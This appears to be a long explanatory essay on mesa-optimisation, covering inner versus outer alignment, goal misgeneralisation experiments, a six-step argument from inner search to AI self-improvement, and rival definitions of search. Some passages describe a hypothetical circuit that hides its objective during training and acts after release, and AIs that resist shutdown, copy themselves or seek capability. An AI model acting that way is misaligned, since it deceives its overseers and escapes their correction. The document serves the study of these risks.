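# Mesa-optimisation: could an optimiser inside a trained model become generally intelligent and seek to improve itself?

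## Base optimisers and the optimisers they can produce

Mesa-optimisation occurs when an optimisation process produces a machine-learning system that itself runs an optimisation process. The outer process is training, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network in small steps until it does well at some task. The inner process happens inside the trained network, which compares possible actions or plans against a goal before it produces an output. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the word in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and described two dangers. A network might become an optimiser without anyone intending it, and its goal might differ from the one its makers trained it on.

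A longer argument from the same starting point holds that an inner search, once training has found it, would become more efficient and more general, and that the system running it would then have a reason to seek more capability for itself. Whether any of this follows depends a good deal on what counts as an optimiser and how training could produce one.

### How training selects a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, combines them using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs other numbers, which people read as a label, a move in a game or the next word of a sentence. An algorithm sets the weights. Programmers give it a loss function, $J$, which is high when the network's outputs on a set of training examples are bad, and the algorithm finds weights that make $J$ low.

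The usual algorithm is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains it with a ball on a landscape in the dark. The position of the ball stands for the weights and the height of the ground for the cost. Nobody can see where the valley is, but one can put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and let it roll a little again. In symbols, each step replaces every weight $\theta_i$ with

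$$\theta_i - \epsilon \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where the fraction is the slope of the cost in the direction of that weight, and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Take a network with a single weight and a cost of $(\theta - 3)^2$. At $\theta = 0$ the cost is 9 and the slope is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6 and the cost drops to 5.76. The next step starts from there. As long as the steps are small enough, each one lowers the cost, and the process comes to rest where the ground is nearly flat. That resting place only has to be lower than its immediate surroundings. There may be a much deeper valley behind the next ridge, and the ball will never reach it.

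Real training sets are too large to go through at every step, so programmers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a new, small, random batch of examples each time. This takes less computation, and it also shakes the ball out of some shallower dips. Hanada gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs include several huskies in snow. The weights may settle on the pattern "snow means dog", and a batch without those photographs can dislodge the weights from it.

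The husky case also shows that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, unless the programmers add a penalty on the weights themselves. If every dog in the training set stood in snow and no cat did, a network that detected dogs and a network that detected snow would get the same score.

### Optimised for something, or optimising for it

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a thing's purpose, which is whatever its designer or training optimised it to do, from its goal, which is whatever it optimises for, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap. Someone designed it by searching through possible shapes and materials for one that reliably kept water in the bottle, so that is its purpose, but the cap has no goal because it doesn't search through anything itself. Every trained network has a purpose in this sense, but an ordinary image classifier probably has no goal.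 Gradient descent searched for weights that gave few errors, and the resulting network just computes a label.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of options (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent meets this definition, since it searches through settings of the weights to minimise the loss. So does a program that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the best predicted result.

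A neural network could meet it too. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, an agent whose network looks ahead through a tree of imagined future states in order to estimate how good each available action is. TreeQN's designers built that search in. The interesting case is a network in which nobody built it in and training found it anyway. There would then be two optimisers, and the 2019 paper supplies names for both, and for what each of them is after:

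- The **base optimiser** is the training process, usually gradient descent, which searches through possible networks.
- The **base objective** is the criterion it selects them by. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, this is generally the total reward the system can expect.
- A **mesa-optimiser** is a trained network that is itself an optimiser.
- The **mesa-objective** is the criterion by which the network's own search selects among its options.

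Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective gradient descent happened to find that led to good scores in training. A trained network may not have a mesa-objective, since it may not be searching for anything.

Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the base objective no longer affects what the network does. A mesa-optimiser will still tend to score well on the base objective in familiar situations, because training selected it for doing so. In unfamiliar situations, its actions follow from its mesa-objective and may score well or badly on the base objective.

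Hubinger and colleagues add a third notion, the behavioural objective, which is what a system appears to be optimising for. Formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would recover. This technique works backwards from a system's actions to the rewards that would explain them. Everything has a behavioural objective, even bricks and bottle caps. A bottle cap's objective is to do exactly what that bottle cap does, and it is not useful to know that the cap always achieves this.

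### Why the definition looks inside

On this account, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so one cannot identify an optimiser by its results alone. This may seem a perverse choice, since a network's behaviour is easy to observe and its algorithm is very hard to observe. Daniel Filan put roughly this objection to Hubinger in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Filan said that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, and asked whether it would be easier to reason about optimisers in terms of behaviour as well.

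Hubinger agreed with the premise but replied that behaviour in training leaves the important question open. One network might learn many heuristics, rules that map a situation to a response without comparing options, while another compares options against an objective. The two can give identical outputs on every training example and then behave quite differently when the examples change. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well. The most cited is a preference for simple solutions. To work out whether these biases favour an inner search, we need to specify what such a search consists of and how simple it is, and a description of behaviour does not help with that.

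This seems right as far as it goes, but the definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that networks were hard enough to interpret that it would be difficult to tell whether a given one qualified. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they allowed that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. There are rival definitions, some of them based on a system's behaviour.

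### Red doors

The paper's toy example shows how two objectives can agree throughout training and differ afterwards. An agent learns to find its way through mazes under an objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so a second objective, $O_{\text{alt}}$, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching anything red, would have given the same rewards in all of them. After training, the agent goes into new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

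| What the agent reaches | Present in training | $O_{\text{base}}$ | $O_{\text{alt}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red door | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door | No | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door | No | 0 | 1 |

If the agent's search scores its options by $O_{\text{base}}$, it walks to the blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call such a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned. If the search uses $O_{\text{alt}}$, the agent walks to the red object, and they call it pseudo-aligned because its objective matched the base objective on past data but not beyond it. This differs from getting lost, which would be mere incompetence, because the pseudo-aligned agent has kept all its skill at solving mazes and uses it to reach the wrong place.

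The inner alignment problem is how to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is how to make the base objective match what the programmers want. Usage has since loosened. In a 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger describes inner alignment as ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways, which also covers a network that uses only heuristics.

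Researchers have since tested agents in mazes of this kind. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). They trained another agent in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained an agent on levels of CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin at the far right end. It later ran to that end past coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

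It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Agents favoured colour over shape in the yellow-line maze, and again in a simplified version of it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used their own mazes to train agents to pursue objects of a fixed colour and shape, and shape tended to matter more than colour. But each agent's preferences were consistent, even though training had not required it to rank objects it had never had to choose between. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each of 108 agents, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach first more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

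All of this evidence concerns behavioural objectives. An agent following a fixed rule that amounted to "steer towards yellow", without any search, could have produced the 89% figure. The experiments therefore support one half of the red-door story, in which a network competently pursues something its makers did not reward, but they do not show whether the agents compared options internally.

### Evolution, daemons and the word "mesa"

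The standard example of a base optimiser producing a mesa-optimiser is natural selection producing humans. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing copies of their genes to later generations. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has fixed. Humans also plan, so they do things that selection never had a chance to favour, such as building computers. Their plans serve their own aims. Hardly anyone cares how common their gene variants are in the population, and some people choose to have no children, which is a very poor result in terms of genetic fitness.

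Hubinger and colleagues use this analogy but do not expect it "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. As their paper notes, evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each weight of a network directly. The human case is good evidence that selecting for one objective can produce an optimiser that pursues another, but much weaker evidence about how often gradient descent would do the same or how general the resulting search would be.

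The comparison is much older than the 2019 paper. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked on SL4, an early mailing list on advanced AI, why humans don't faithfully serve their genes, and what people trying to build a friendly superintelligence might learn from that. Dai later reprinted the message as *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, commenting that it had gone mostly unnoticed and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later supported the 2019 paper, probably reinvented the idea around 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Optimization daemons*, which gave the idea its first widely used name, probably dates from about the same time, according to LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*. Yudkowsky wrote that heavy optimisation pressure could end up "crystallizing" a system into a new optimiser, a daemon of the old one, so that humans are daemons of natural selection.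 He also imagined a daemon emerging inside an advanced AI and suddenly taking it over.

Hubinger and colleagues thought this vocabulary was misleading and its associations too human, so they replaced it. They chose "mesa", which they say is Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser sits one level above the training process and tunes it, while a mesa-optimiser sits one level below.

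In the 2019 framework, the mesa-optimiser is the network itself, described by the kind of algorithm it runs. The earlier name, "daemon", suggested a small agent living among the weights with designs on the rest of the network. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it strengthens the beginnings of a search if they happen to lower the loss. For the most part, it does not resemble an intelligent agent that decides to make itself a deputy.

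## The argument from inner search to self-improvement, in six steps

A network that played noughts and crosses by scoring every empty square and choosing the best one would be a harmless mesa-optimiser. Arguing that a mesa-optimiser could become generally intelligent and try to improve itself requires several more claims. No single author sets them all out in order, so the list below reconstructs the argument from several authors, who wrote years apart and often about different things.

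1. Varied tasks reward an inner search. A network that meets many different situations scores better if it works out what to do in each than if it relies on learned heuristics alone.
2. Gradient descent can find such a search by small steps, each roughly an improvement on the last.
3. Once found, the search becomes general. It comes to accept goals from a wide class and return a plan for each, where before it might only have ranked chess moves.
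4. The search keeps getting stronger as it gets more computation.
5. The system has a goal that more capability would serve, and so has a reason to seek more.
6. It has some means of gaining that capability, such as changing its own code, training a successor or getting hold of more hardware.

If all six steps hold, the system has a reason to make itself more capable and a way to do it. The improved system would be in the same position, so the process could repeat.

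### Who holds which step

Hubinger and colleagues argue for step 1. They expect search to cope better than fixed heuristics when most of the situations a network meets are new to it, though they call the model behind this expectation a toy with many questionable assumptions. They discuss step 2 but leave it open, and they do not assert the later steps. They particularly worry about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures "generalize to the real world", which is roughly where step 3 would lead, but they don't argue that training will produce them.

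Yudkowsky's Arbital essay on daemons goes further in fewer words. It says that a daemon may be "even an intelligence", and adds that human brains' capabilities grew very quickly once they began to share what they had worked out. This loosely covers the first three steps, based on the single case of humans.

An online essay, *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, comes closest to setting out the whole chain. In grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in January 2022, a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones. Then, after a long stretch of further training in which little seems to change, it suddenly does well on the new ones too. The essay proposes that an inner search could arise just as abruptly. In its story, a small optimising circuit takes over part of a task because it is simpler than the memorised answers it replaces. It extends its reasoning to more cases,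 works out that training is selecting it by some criterion, and serves that criterion for the time being. The story ends after the product's release, when the circuit notices that the selection has changed and decides it is time "to try a few things".

Those things need not include self-improvement, so step 6 is missing. The circuit's motive is to keep its share of control over the network, which is similar to step 5 but not quite the same claim. The essay also lacks step 4. Its author suspects that the first optimiser would use the same computational resources much better than its competitors, but that tells us little about what it would do with ten times as much.

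One possible argument for step 4 is the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote him as saying that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation. The slides' examples of search include best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the best, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves in a game. People generally write the code for searches like these, so we would need a further argument to show that a search that gradient descent has found inside a network would scale in the same way.

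*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) cites a 1965 version of the last two steps by I. J. Good. Omohundro also held both in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better from then on, so Omohundro expected sufficiently powerful systems to be strongly motivated to do it. He also expected them to treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. For example, a system whose designers had given it a revulsion to changing its own code might build other agents to do the modified computations for it.

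Others reject step 5. Salib thinks that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, denies that an agent with randomly selected desires would probably make choices that enhance its own cognition. On step 6, Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing that systems capable of recursive self-improvement did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

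Steps 1 and 2 come from people asking what training produces, while steps 5 and 6 come from people who start with a system that already has goals. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", whether it consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or something else. A small search that ranks chess moves would satisfy steps 1 and 2, but it is nothing like the agent Omohundro had in mind. The argument relies entirely on steps 3 and 4, generality and growth, to get from such a search to such an agent.

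### Two meanings of "an incentive to improve"

Hubinger and colleagues, writing about mesa-optimisation, and Omohundro, writing about self-improvement, mean different things by "incentive". Hubinger and colleagues ask how far mesa-optimisers "will be incentivized", by which they mean selection pressure, the tendency of training to keep whatever scores better. When Omohundro says that a self-improving AI "will feel an incentive" to remove its own irrationalities, he means an instrumental incentive, a reason the system itself has because of a goal it is already pursuing.

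Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two independent reasons for expecting any very powerful agent to be highly optimised. One is that the practical ways of producing such an agent tend to involve strong optimisation, and the other is that the agent would apply strong optimisation to itself.

They are easy to confuse. Someone might argue that because training rewards a chess network for searching better, the network has an incentive to search better, and then conclude that it has an incentive to get a faster computer, since that would help it search better.

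The argument starts with an ordinary claim about selection pressure and ends with a claim about the network's own reasons. It connects them with the phrase "has an incentive to search better", which can mean either that training favours better search or that the network has a reason to improve its own search. If the network's search ranks legal chess moves, getting a faster computer is not among its options, because no legal move will obtain one. The network may not represent the existence of computers at all. Training could therefore improve the network's search for years without giving the network any reason to seek a better one.

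This ambiguity makes the case look much stronger than it is, because the plentiful evidence that training improves networks, including every falling loss curve, can be mistaken for evidence for step 5. Omohundro argued that a chess robot would resist being turned off and would break into other machines to copy itself, but his robot, unlike the chess network, chooses among actions in the world and predicts their effects.

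The two kinds of incentive would also have different effects. Omohundro pointed out that evolution and economic competition only act on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a system examining its own structure could consider all its possible weaknesses. Gradient descent is similarly limited. It corrects faults that raise the loss on the training examples, mostly leaves other faults alone, and stops when training ends. An instrumental incentive could persist after training and lead the system to develop abilities that no training example required.

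Selection pressure might still produce an instrumental incentive. In the grokking story, the circuit does better at its task by recognising that training is selecting it, so training favours a system that reasons about its own situation. This is possible, but it is an additional claim that needs its own evidence.

### "Easy to find" and "easy to scale"

Critics often object that the argument assumes inner search is easy to find and easy to scale. These are separate assumptions, and the argument relies on them at different steps.

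Step 2 includes the condition "easy to find". Training might never reach a search algorithm even if it were the best solution to a task, just as the rolling ball never reaches the deeper valley. Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. Some networks may also be unable to contain a search algorithm. Yudkowsky guessed that networks with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon, however hard anyone optimised them.

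"Easy to scale" belongs to step 4, which concerns what happens to a search that training has already found. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that a trained network can do only so much optimisation because its computation is limited. Raising that limit helps only if the search can use the extra computation, and a routine that always compares four options will still compare four on a faster machine.

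Either assumption could be true without the other, so an objection to one doesn't refute the other. If inner search is easy for training to find but scales badly, many networks may contain small searches that never become very capable. If it is hard to find but scales well, years of networks without it would be poor evidence about what happens after the first one appears. People who say that "search is unlikely in neural networks" should therefore specify whether they mean that training is unlikely to find it or that it is unlikely to scale well.

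### What is left when a step fails

Steps 1 and 2 explain how a trained network could come to contain a search that nobody designed. If either step is false, there is much less reason to worry about unintended optimisers. The rest of the argument may still hold, because programmers can build a search in by hand, as they did for the strongest Go and chess programs of the 2010s, and steps 3 to 6 can start from that search. Competent agents can also have the wrong aims without using search at all, which may have been true of the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun.

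If inner searches do appear but stay narrow, step 3 fails. The inner alignment problem remains within whatever domain the search covers, so a maze-solver that heads for red objects is still pseudo-aligned. But the conclusion about general intelligence no longer follows. The conclusion about self-improvement mostly fails too, because a search confined to mazes cannot consider improving itself. The exception is a narrow search whose domain is the design of machine-learning systems.

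If step 4 fails, the search would be limited but not necessarily safe. A general inner optimiser with a bad goal could still exist at a fixed level of ability, and it might seek other improvements, such as better information or a different design. But it would have less reason to seek more computation if more computation helped it little.

If step 5 fails, the system has no reason of its own to seek capability, but developers may still make it more capable by continuing to train it. They may also have it work on its successor. Der Spiegel describes recursive self-improvement as improvement that proceeds in a loop. Such a loop needs neither inner search nor a wish to improve, so its arrival would not by itself confirm the argument.

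If only step 6 failed, the system would have a reason to improve itself but no way to do so. That is enough to conclude that an inner optimiser could *seek* to improve itself. The failure would provide some safety, but only while the system lacked the means.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of being true given that all the earlier ones are. These figures are invented, and nobody should take them as an estimate. Multiplying them through gives:

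| Steps granted | Claim reached | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varied tasks reward an inner search | 80% |
| 1–2 | Gradient descent can find one | 64% |
| 1–3 | The search becomes general | 51% |
| 1–4 | It keeps growing with computation | 41% |
| 1–5 | The system has a reason to seek more capability | 33% |
| 1–6 | It also has the means | 26% |

Six claims that each look quite likely yield a conclusion that is probably false. This calculation is a useful check on the feeling that plausible steps must lead to a plausible conclusion, but it is easy to misuse. It works only because each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold. People who estimate each step separately and then multiply are treating the steps as independent, and they aren't. If each step separately had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding could be anything from 0 to 80%. It would be 80%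 if the steps always held or failed together. It would be 0 if at least one step failed in every case, which is possible because six 20% chances of failure add up to more than 100%.

Some of the dependence between the steps strengthens the argument. A general search is much more able than a narrow one to represent its own hardware as something worth improving, so step 3 makes steps 5 and 6 more likely. But Salib argues that an AI able to build a better version of itself may well be able to see that the new version might not share its goals and might get rid of the original. On this view, the abilities that make step 6 true tend to make step 5 false, at least until the AI has learned how to align its successors. Salib therefore predicts that, if the AIs get to decide, progress will level off for a time once they reach roughly human ability.

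## What counts as search inside a network

The first four steps of the argument all concern an inner search, and people who dispute them often mean different things by "search". The 2019 definition of an optimiser uses the word without defining it. In August 2022, two writers on the forum LessWrong who were arguing about whether training would produce inner search found that they meant different things by it.

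### Comparing candidates, or turning goals into plans

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Gradient descent clearly counts as search, while a thermostat clearly does not. A network that ran five steps of gradient descent before choosing an action would not be very search-like, because whatever set up those steps would have contributed most to the choice.

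Two days later, Wentworth (2022) gave a much more permissive account in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. It describes a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. The process can use any mechanism. Checking whether the search succeeded still requires evaluating consequences, but the search itself need not work by evaluating them.

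Wentworth was reacting to people who pictured search as "babble and prune", generating whole candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones. People seldom plan like that. Someone with a full diary who needs groceries looks for a free slot first, because time is the tightest constraint, and ignores the choice of shop, because there are a dozen. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, so they pick a slot at the end of the day, without ever listing complete shopping trips and scoring them.

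Even A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, builds up partial routes rather than comparing many complete ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might build routes through places like Sacramento and Portland. At each step, it extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The straight-line distance to Seattle is often a good enough estimate.

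Neither definition contains the other, so calling Vendrov's narrow and Wentworth's wide is only a convenience. The wide definition allows any internal process, but the process must be able to pursue a range of goals. The noughts-and-crosses player from the start of the six-step argument meets the narrow definition but not the wide one, because nobody can give it a different goal.

It isn't clear which of these Hubinger and colleagues meant. Vendrov thought Hubinger's notion was closer to Wentworth's, and Wentworth also reads the 2019 argument as one about general-purpose search. The wording of the 2019 definition fits the narrow reading better, because it includes a space of options and an explicit objective. But the paper's reason for expecting search, which is that search copes with unfamiliar situations, applies to both readings.

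### Selection and control

Vendrov's definition comes from Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the mesa-optimisation paper. Demski thought people were using "optimiser" for two quite different things. A selection process can try any option and gets feedback on each. It can make bad attempts because only its final output matters. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but every adjustment affects the result and it gets no feedback on the courses it doesn't take. To judge how well it optimises, an observer has to compare its flight with hypothetical flights, and different observers may choose different ones.

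A chess program does both selection and control. It controls the game, in which every move is final, and it chooses each move by selecting among simulated positions. Demski regards putting a selection process inside a controller as the best way we know to build a powerful controller. The same distinction separates two kinds of inner optimiser in trained networks, which Demski calls mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers. A mesa-controller steers towards some result without comparing options.

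The 2019 definition excludes mesa-controllers, and Demski was not sure that it should. Plants have no apparent explicit target and do not plan, yet they achieve complex things in complex surroundings. A network that worked this way might be badly misaligned, although it would not plan a betrayal.

Demski's attempts to separate selection from control more sharply ran into counterexamples. He considered defining selection by its perfect feedback, but stochastic gradient descent has noisy feedback and still selects, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. His best candidate was that selection works "offline", where only the end result counts, and control works "online", where each outcome counts, but natural selection looks online and is plainly selection. He also suggested that the two words might describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system,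 and he ended the essay still somewhat confused.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, divides optimisers by when they do the work. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each new situation $x$ on the spot:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(x, a),$$

where $U$ scores each possible response $a$. An amortised optimiser learns from a set of situations $x_i$ and good responses $a_i$. Training looks for the weights $\phi$ that minimise the total error,

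$$\sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i), a_i\big),$$

and afterwards the system just outputs $f_\phi(x)$. The name comes from accounting, because the high cost of learning is spread over many cheap uses.

In principle, a chess program that uses direct optimisation needs only the rules and a huge amount of computation, whereas one that uses amortised optimisation must be trained on millions of games. Most practical systems that use direct optimisation mix the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, used a network's learned guesses to decide which branches of its search to examine. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" (2023) therefore treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

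Almost all training of neural networks is amortised optimisation. Millidge therefore restates the question of mesa-optimisation as whether such training will produce a direct optimiser inside the network. Training might produce one on problems where the best way to predict the solution is to solve the problem.

### Six hard cases

The table applies all these definitions to the same six cases. Vendrov, Wentworth, Demski and Millidge gave some of the verdicts themselves, and the others are what their definitions seem to imply.

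| Case | Compares candidates? (narrow) | Turns many goals into plans? (wide) | Selection or control? | Direct or amortised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Control | Neither, though its fixed rule is closer to amortised |
| Lookup table | No | Only if it is vast | Control, if it steers anything | Amortised |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | Disputed | Neither fits well | Direct |
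| A* path search | Yes | Yes, for routes | Selection | Direct |
| AlphaZero's policy network without tree search | Perhaps a few | No | Control, perhaps with selection inside | Amortised, perhaps with something direct inside |
| Person planning a shopping trip | Barely | Yes | Control, with some selection inside | Both |

Gauss-Jordan elimination is a method for solving simultaneous equations. Given $x + y = 5$ and $x - y = 1$, one subtracts the second equation from the first to get $2y = 4$, so $y = 2$ and $x = 3$. The method reaches the answer without trying any pairs of numbers. Vendrov thought it would be very odd to call this search, and complained that the wide definition would include it because it takes in a problem and returns a solution. Oliver Sourbut made much the same objection in a comment on Wentworth's essay, using the example of matrix inversion. Sourbut thinks search has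 to involve weighing proposals, even if the first is good enough to accept.

Another reader objected that the wide definition covered lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This rules out ordinary tables, but it is unclear whether it rules out Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves infinitely many problems of one kind. An impossibly large table that stored a good plan for every goal in a broad class would still meet the definition. The 2019 paper looked inside the system to distinguish such a table from search.

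AlphaZero, a game-playing program, searches through tens of thousands of positions before each move, but its policy network takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move in a single forward pass. Vendrov expected that the network alone was not searching. But because training teaches it to imitate the results of a search, it might go wrong in similar ways to a search.

There is some evidence that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine, looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that in some positions the network represents its own best future move and relies on that in choosing the present one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that disrupting the squares involved in one sequence of moves often made the network switch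 to another, which may mean that it compares several lines of play rather than following only one. If so, the search is still very small by AlphaZero's standards.

The shopper is the most awkward case. Vendrov estimated that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities when solving a problem, and called this "not very search-like". Millidge says people act almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar, and switch to direct optimisation when it is new and they have the energy. So humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimiser, only just qualify under the narrow definition.

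### What turns on the choice

Under the wide definition, inner search is likely to appear in any network that becomes capable enough, because a system that handles many kinds of problem needs some way to get from goals to plans. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought it nearly tautological that enough training would produce general search. Wentworth gives more specific reasons, but the wide definition makes that conclusion easy to reach too. Knowing that a network meets the definition tells us that it is a competent planner, but not whether it has a goal of its own or just pursues whatever goal it receives, or how strange a plan it would consider.

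Inner search is less likely under the narrow definition, and Vendrov argues that comparing candidates takes computation that a network could use for better rules. Finding such a search would be more informative, however, because a process that picks the highest-scoring option may choose one unlike anything in its training. Vendrov suspects that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. Millidge similarly expects a direct optimiser with enough computation to depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, and an amortised one to stay mostly close to it.

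It would be a mistake to argue that inner search is likely in the wide sense and then attribute to it the dangers of search in the narrow sense. A network that compares few candidates, or none, could still be dangerous, since people can do great harm while comparing only a few dozen.

The six-step argument depends on both definitions. A narrow search is enough for steps 1 and 2. Step 3 requires that search to accept many goals, so it must also meet the wide definition. Step 4 is easiest for a process that can examine more candidates, so a general planner that worked entirely by fixed rules could satisfy step 3 but fail step 4.

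### What to look for in a network

*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that nobody knows what to look for when checking a trained network for search. Measuring optimisation power isn't enough. A process that finds one solution among $2^N$ candidates does $N$ bits of optimisation, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. But an image classifier also narrows a vast range of possible images down to one label, and that isn't the kind of optimisation people worry about.

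The narrowing may also happen without any visible list of candidates. Chess masters remember positions from real games by treating familiar groups of pieces as single units, which excludes most arrangements of the board from the start. Their memory advantage over weaker players disappears on random boards. A player might also search through threats that need answering rather than moves. A researcher who looked inside such a player for candidate moves could miss the search.

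Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity, but the results can be misleading. A probe that appears to detect king safety in AlphaZero may actually be detecting the number of pieces on the board. If a probe for candidate moves finds none, the network may still store them in a form the probe cannot read. *Searching for Search* suggests looking instead for a part of the network that holds the goal, separate from the part that uses it, because a search that accepts many goals must receive each one as an input.

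A reply, *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), attempts a full definition of search: any process that generates options, whether actions, outcomes or points in between, and keeps revising them until it settles on one action. The essay calls this definition "useless" because it is too broad to guide anyone looking inside a network, and notes that even a thermostat could count as searching over "up" and "down". It proposes looking instead for ten smaller operations, such as generating, evaluating and eliminating options, but doubts that the whole project is worth pursuing.

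Experimenters have mostly avoided the problem by testing for "planning", which they can define more tightly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. In a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they probed for planned moves, looked for signs that the agent drops or repairs bad plans, and then altered the plans inside the network to see whether its behaviour changed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described such a network's method in enough detail that it matters less whether one calls it search. The network extends plans from both the boxes and the goals, and prunes those that hit obstacles.

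Tests for language models are less strict. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require that the model have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and that the same representation shape the words leading up to it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" should choose "an" over "a" because of the later word. They argue that being able to decode a future word is not enough, since one could do that with a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. But a model could meet both conditions by representing a single later word without considering any alternatives, so passing this test does not establish search in the narrow sense.

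Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use similar conditions and add a "can't say" category for cases such as when the future word already appears in the prompt. They found no planning when Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed a rhyme. Earlier researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead for the same rhyme. Haiku had two possible endings active in advance, "rabbit" and "habit", and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". That is closer to having candidates, but it does not show that Haiku scored them against each other.

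Even with agreed criteria, a negative result is hard to interpret. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports tests of the rhyming result on several open models, covering 8,640 composed lines. The tests found nothing at the line break, where Haiku's plan had appeared, that controlled the coming rhyme. The paper gives three possible explanations: the models were too small to plan, they had plans that the paper's tools could not detect, or they chose each rhyme only when they reached it. The data could not test the first explanation.

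## Why training on varied tasks could reward an inner optimiser

A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a player doesn't need to score every empty square. A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues uses the game as an example of a task for which training would not favour an optimiser. Chess has far too many positions for training to settle a good move for each, and the best chess programs of the time combined learned heuristics with search written by programmers. The paper attributes the advantage of search to the variety of situations a system meets, and supports this with a simple calculation.

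### A budget of bits

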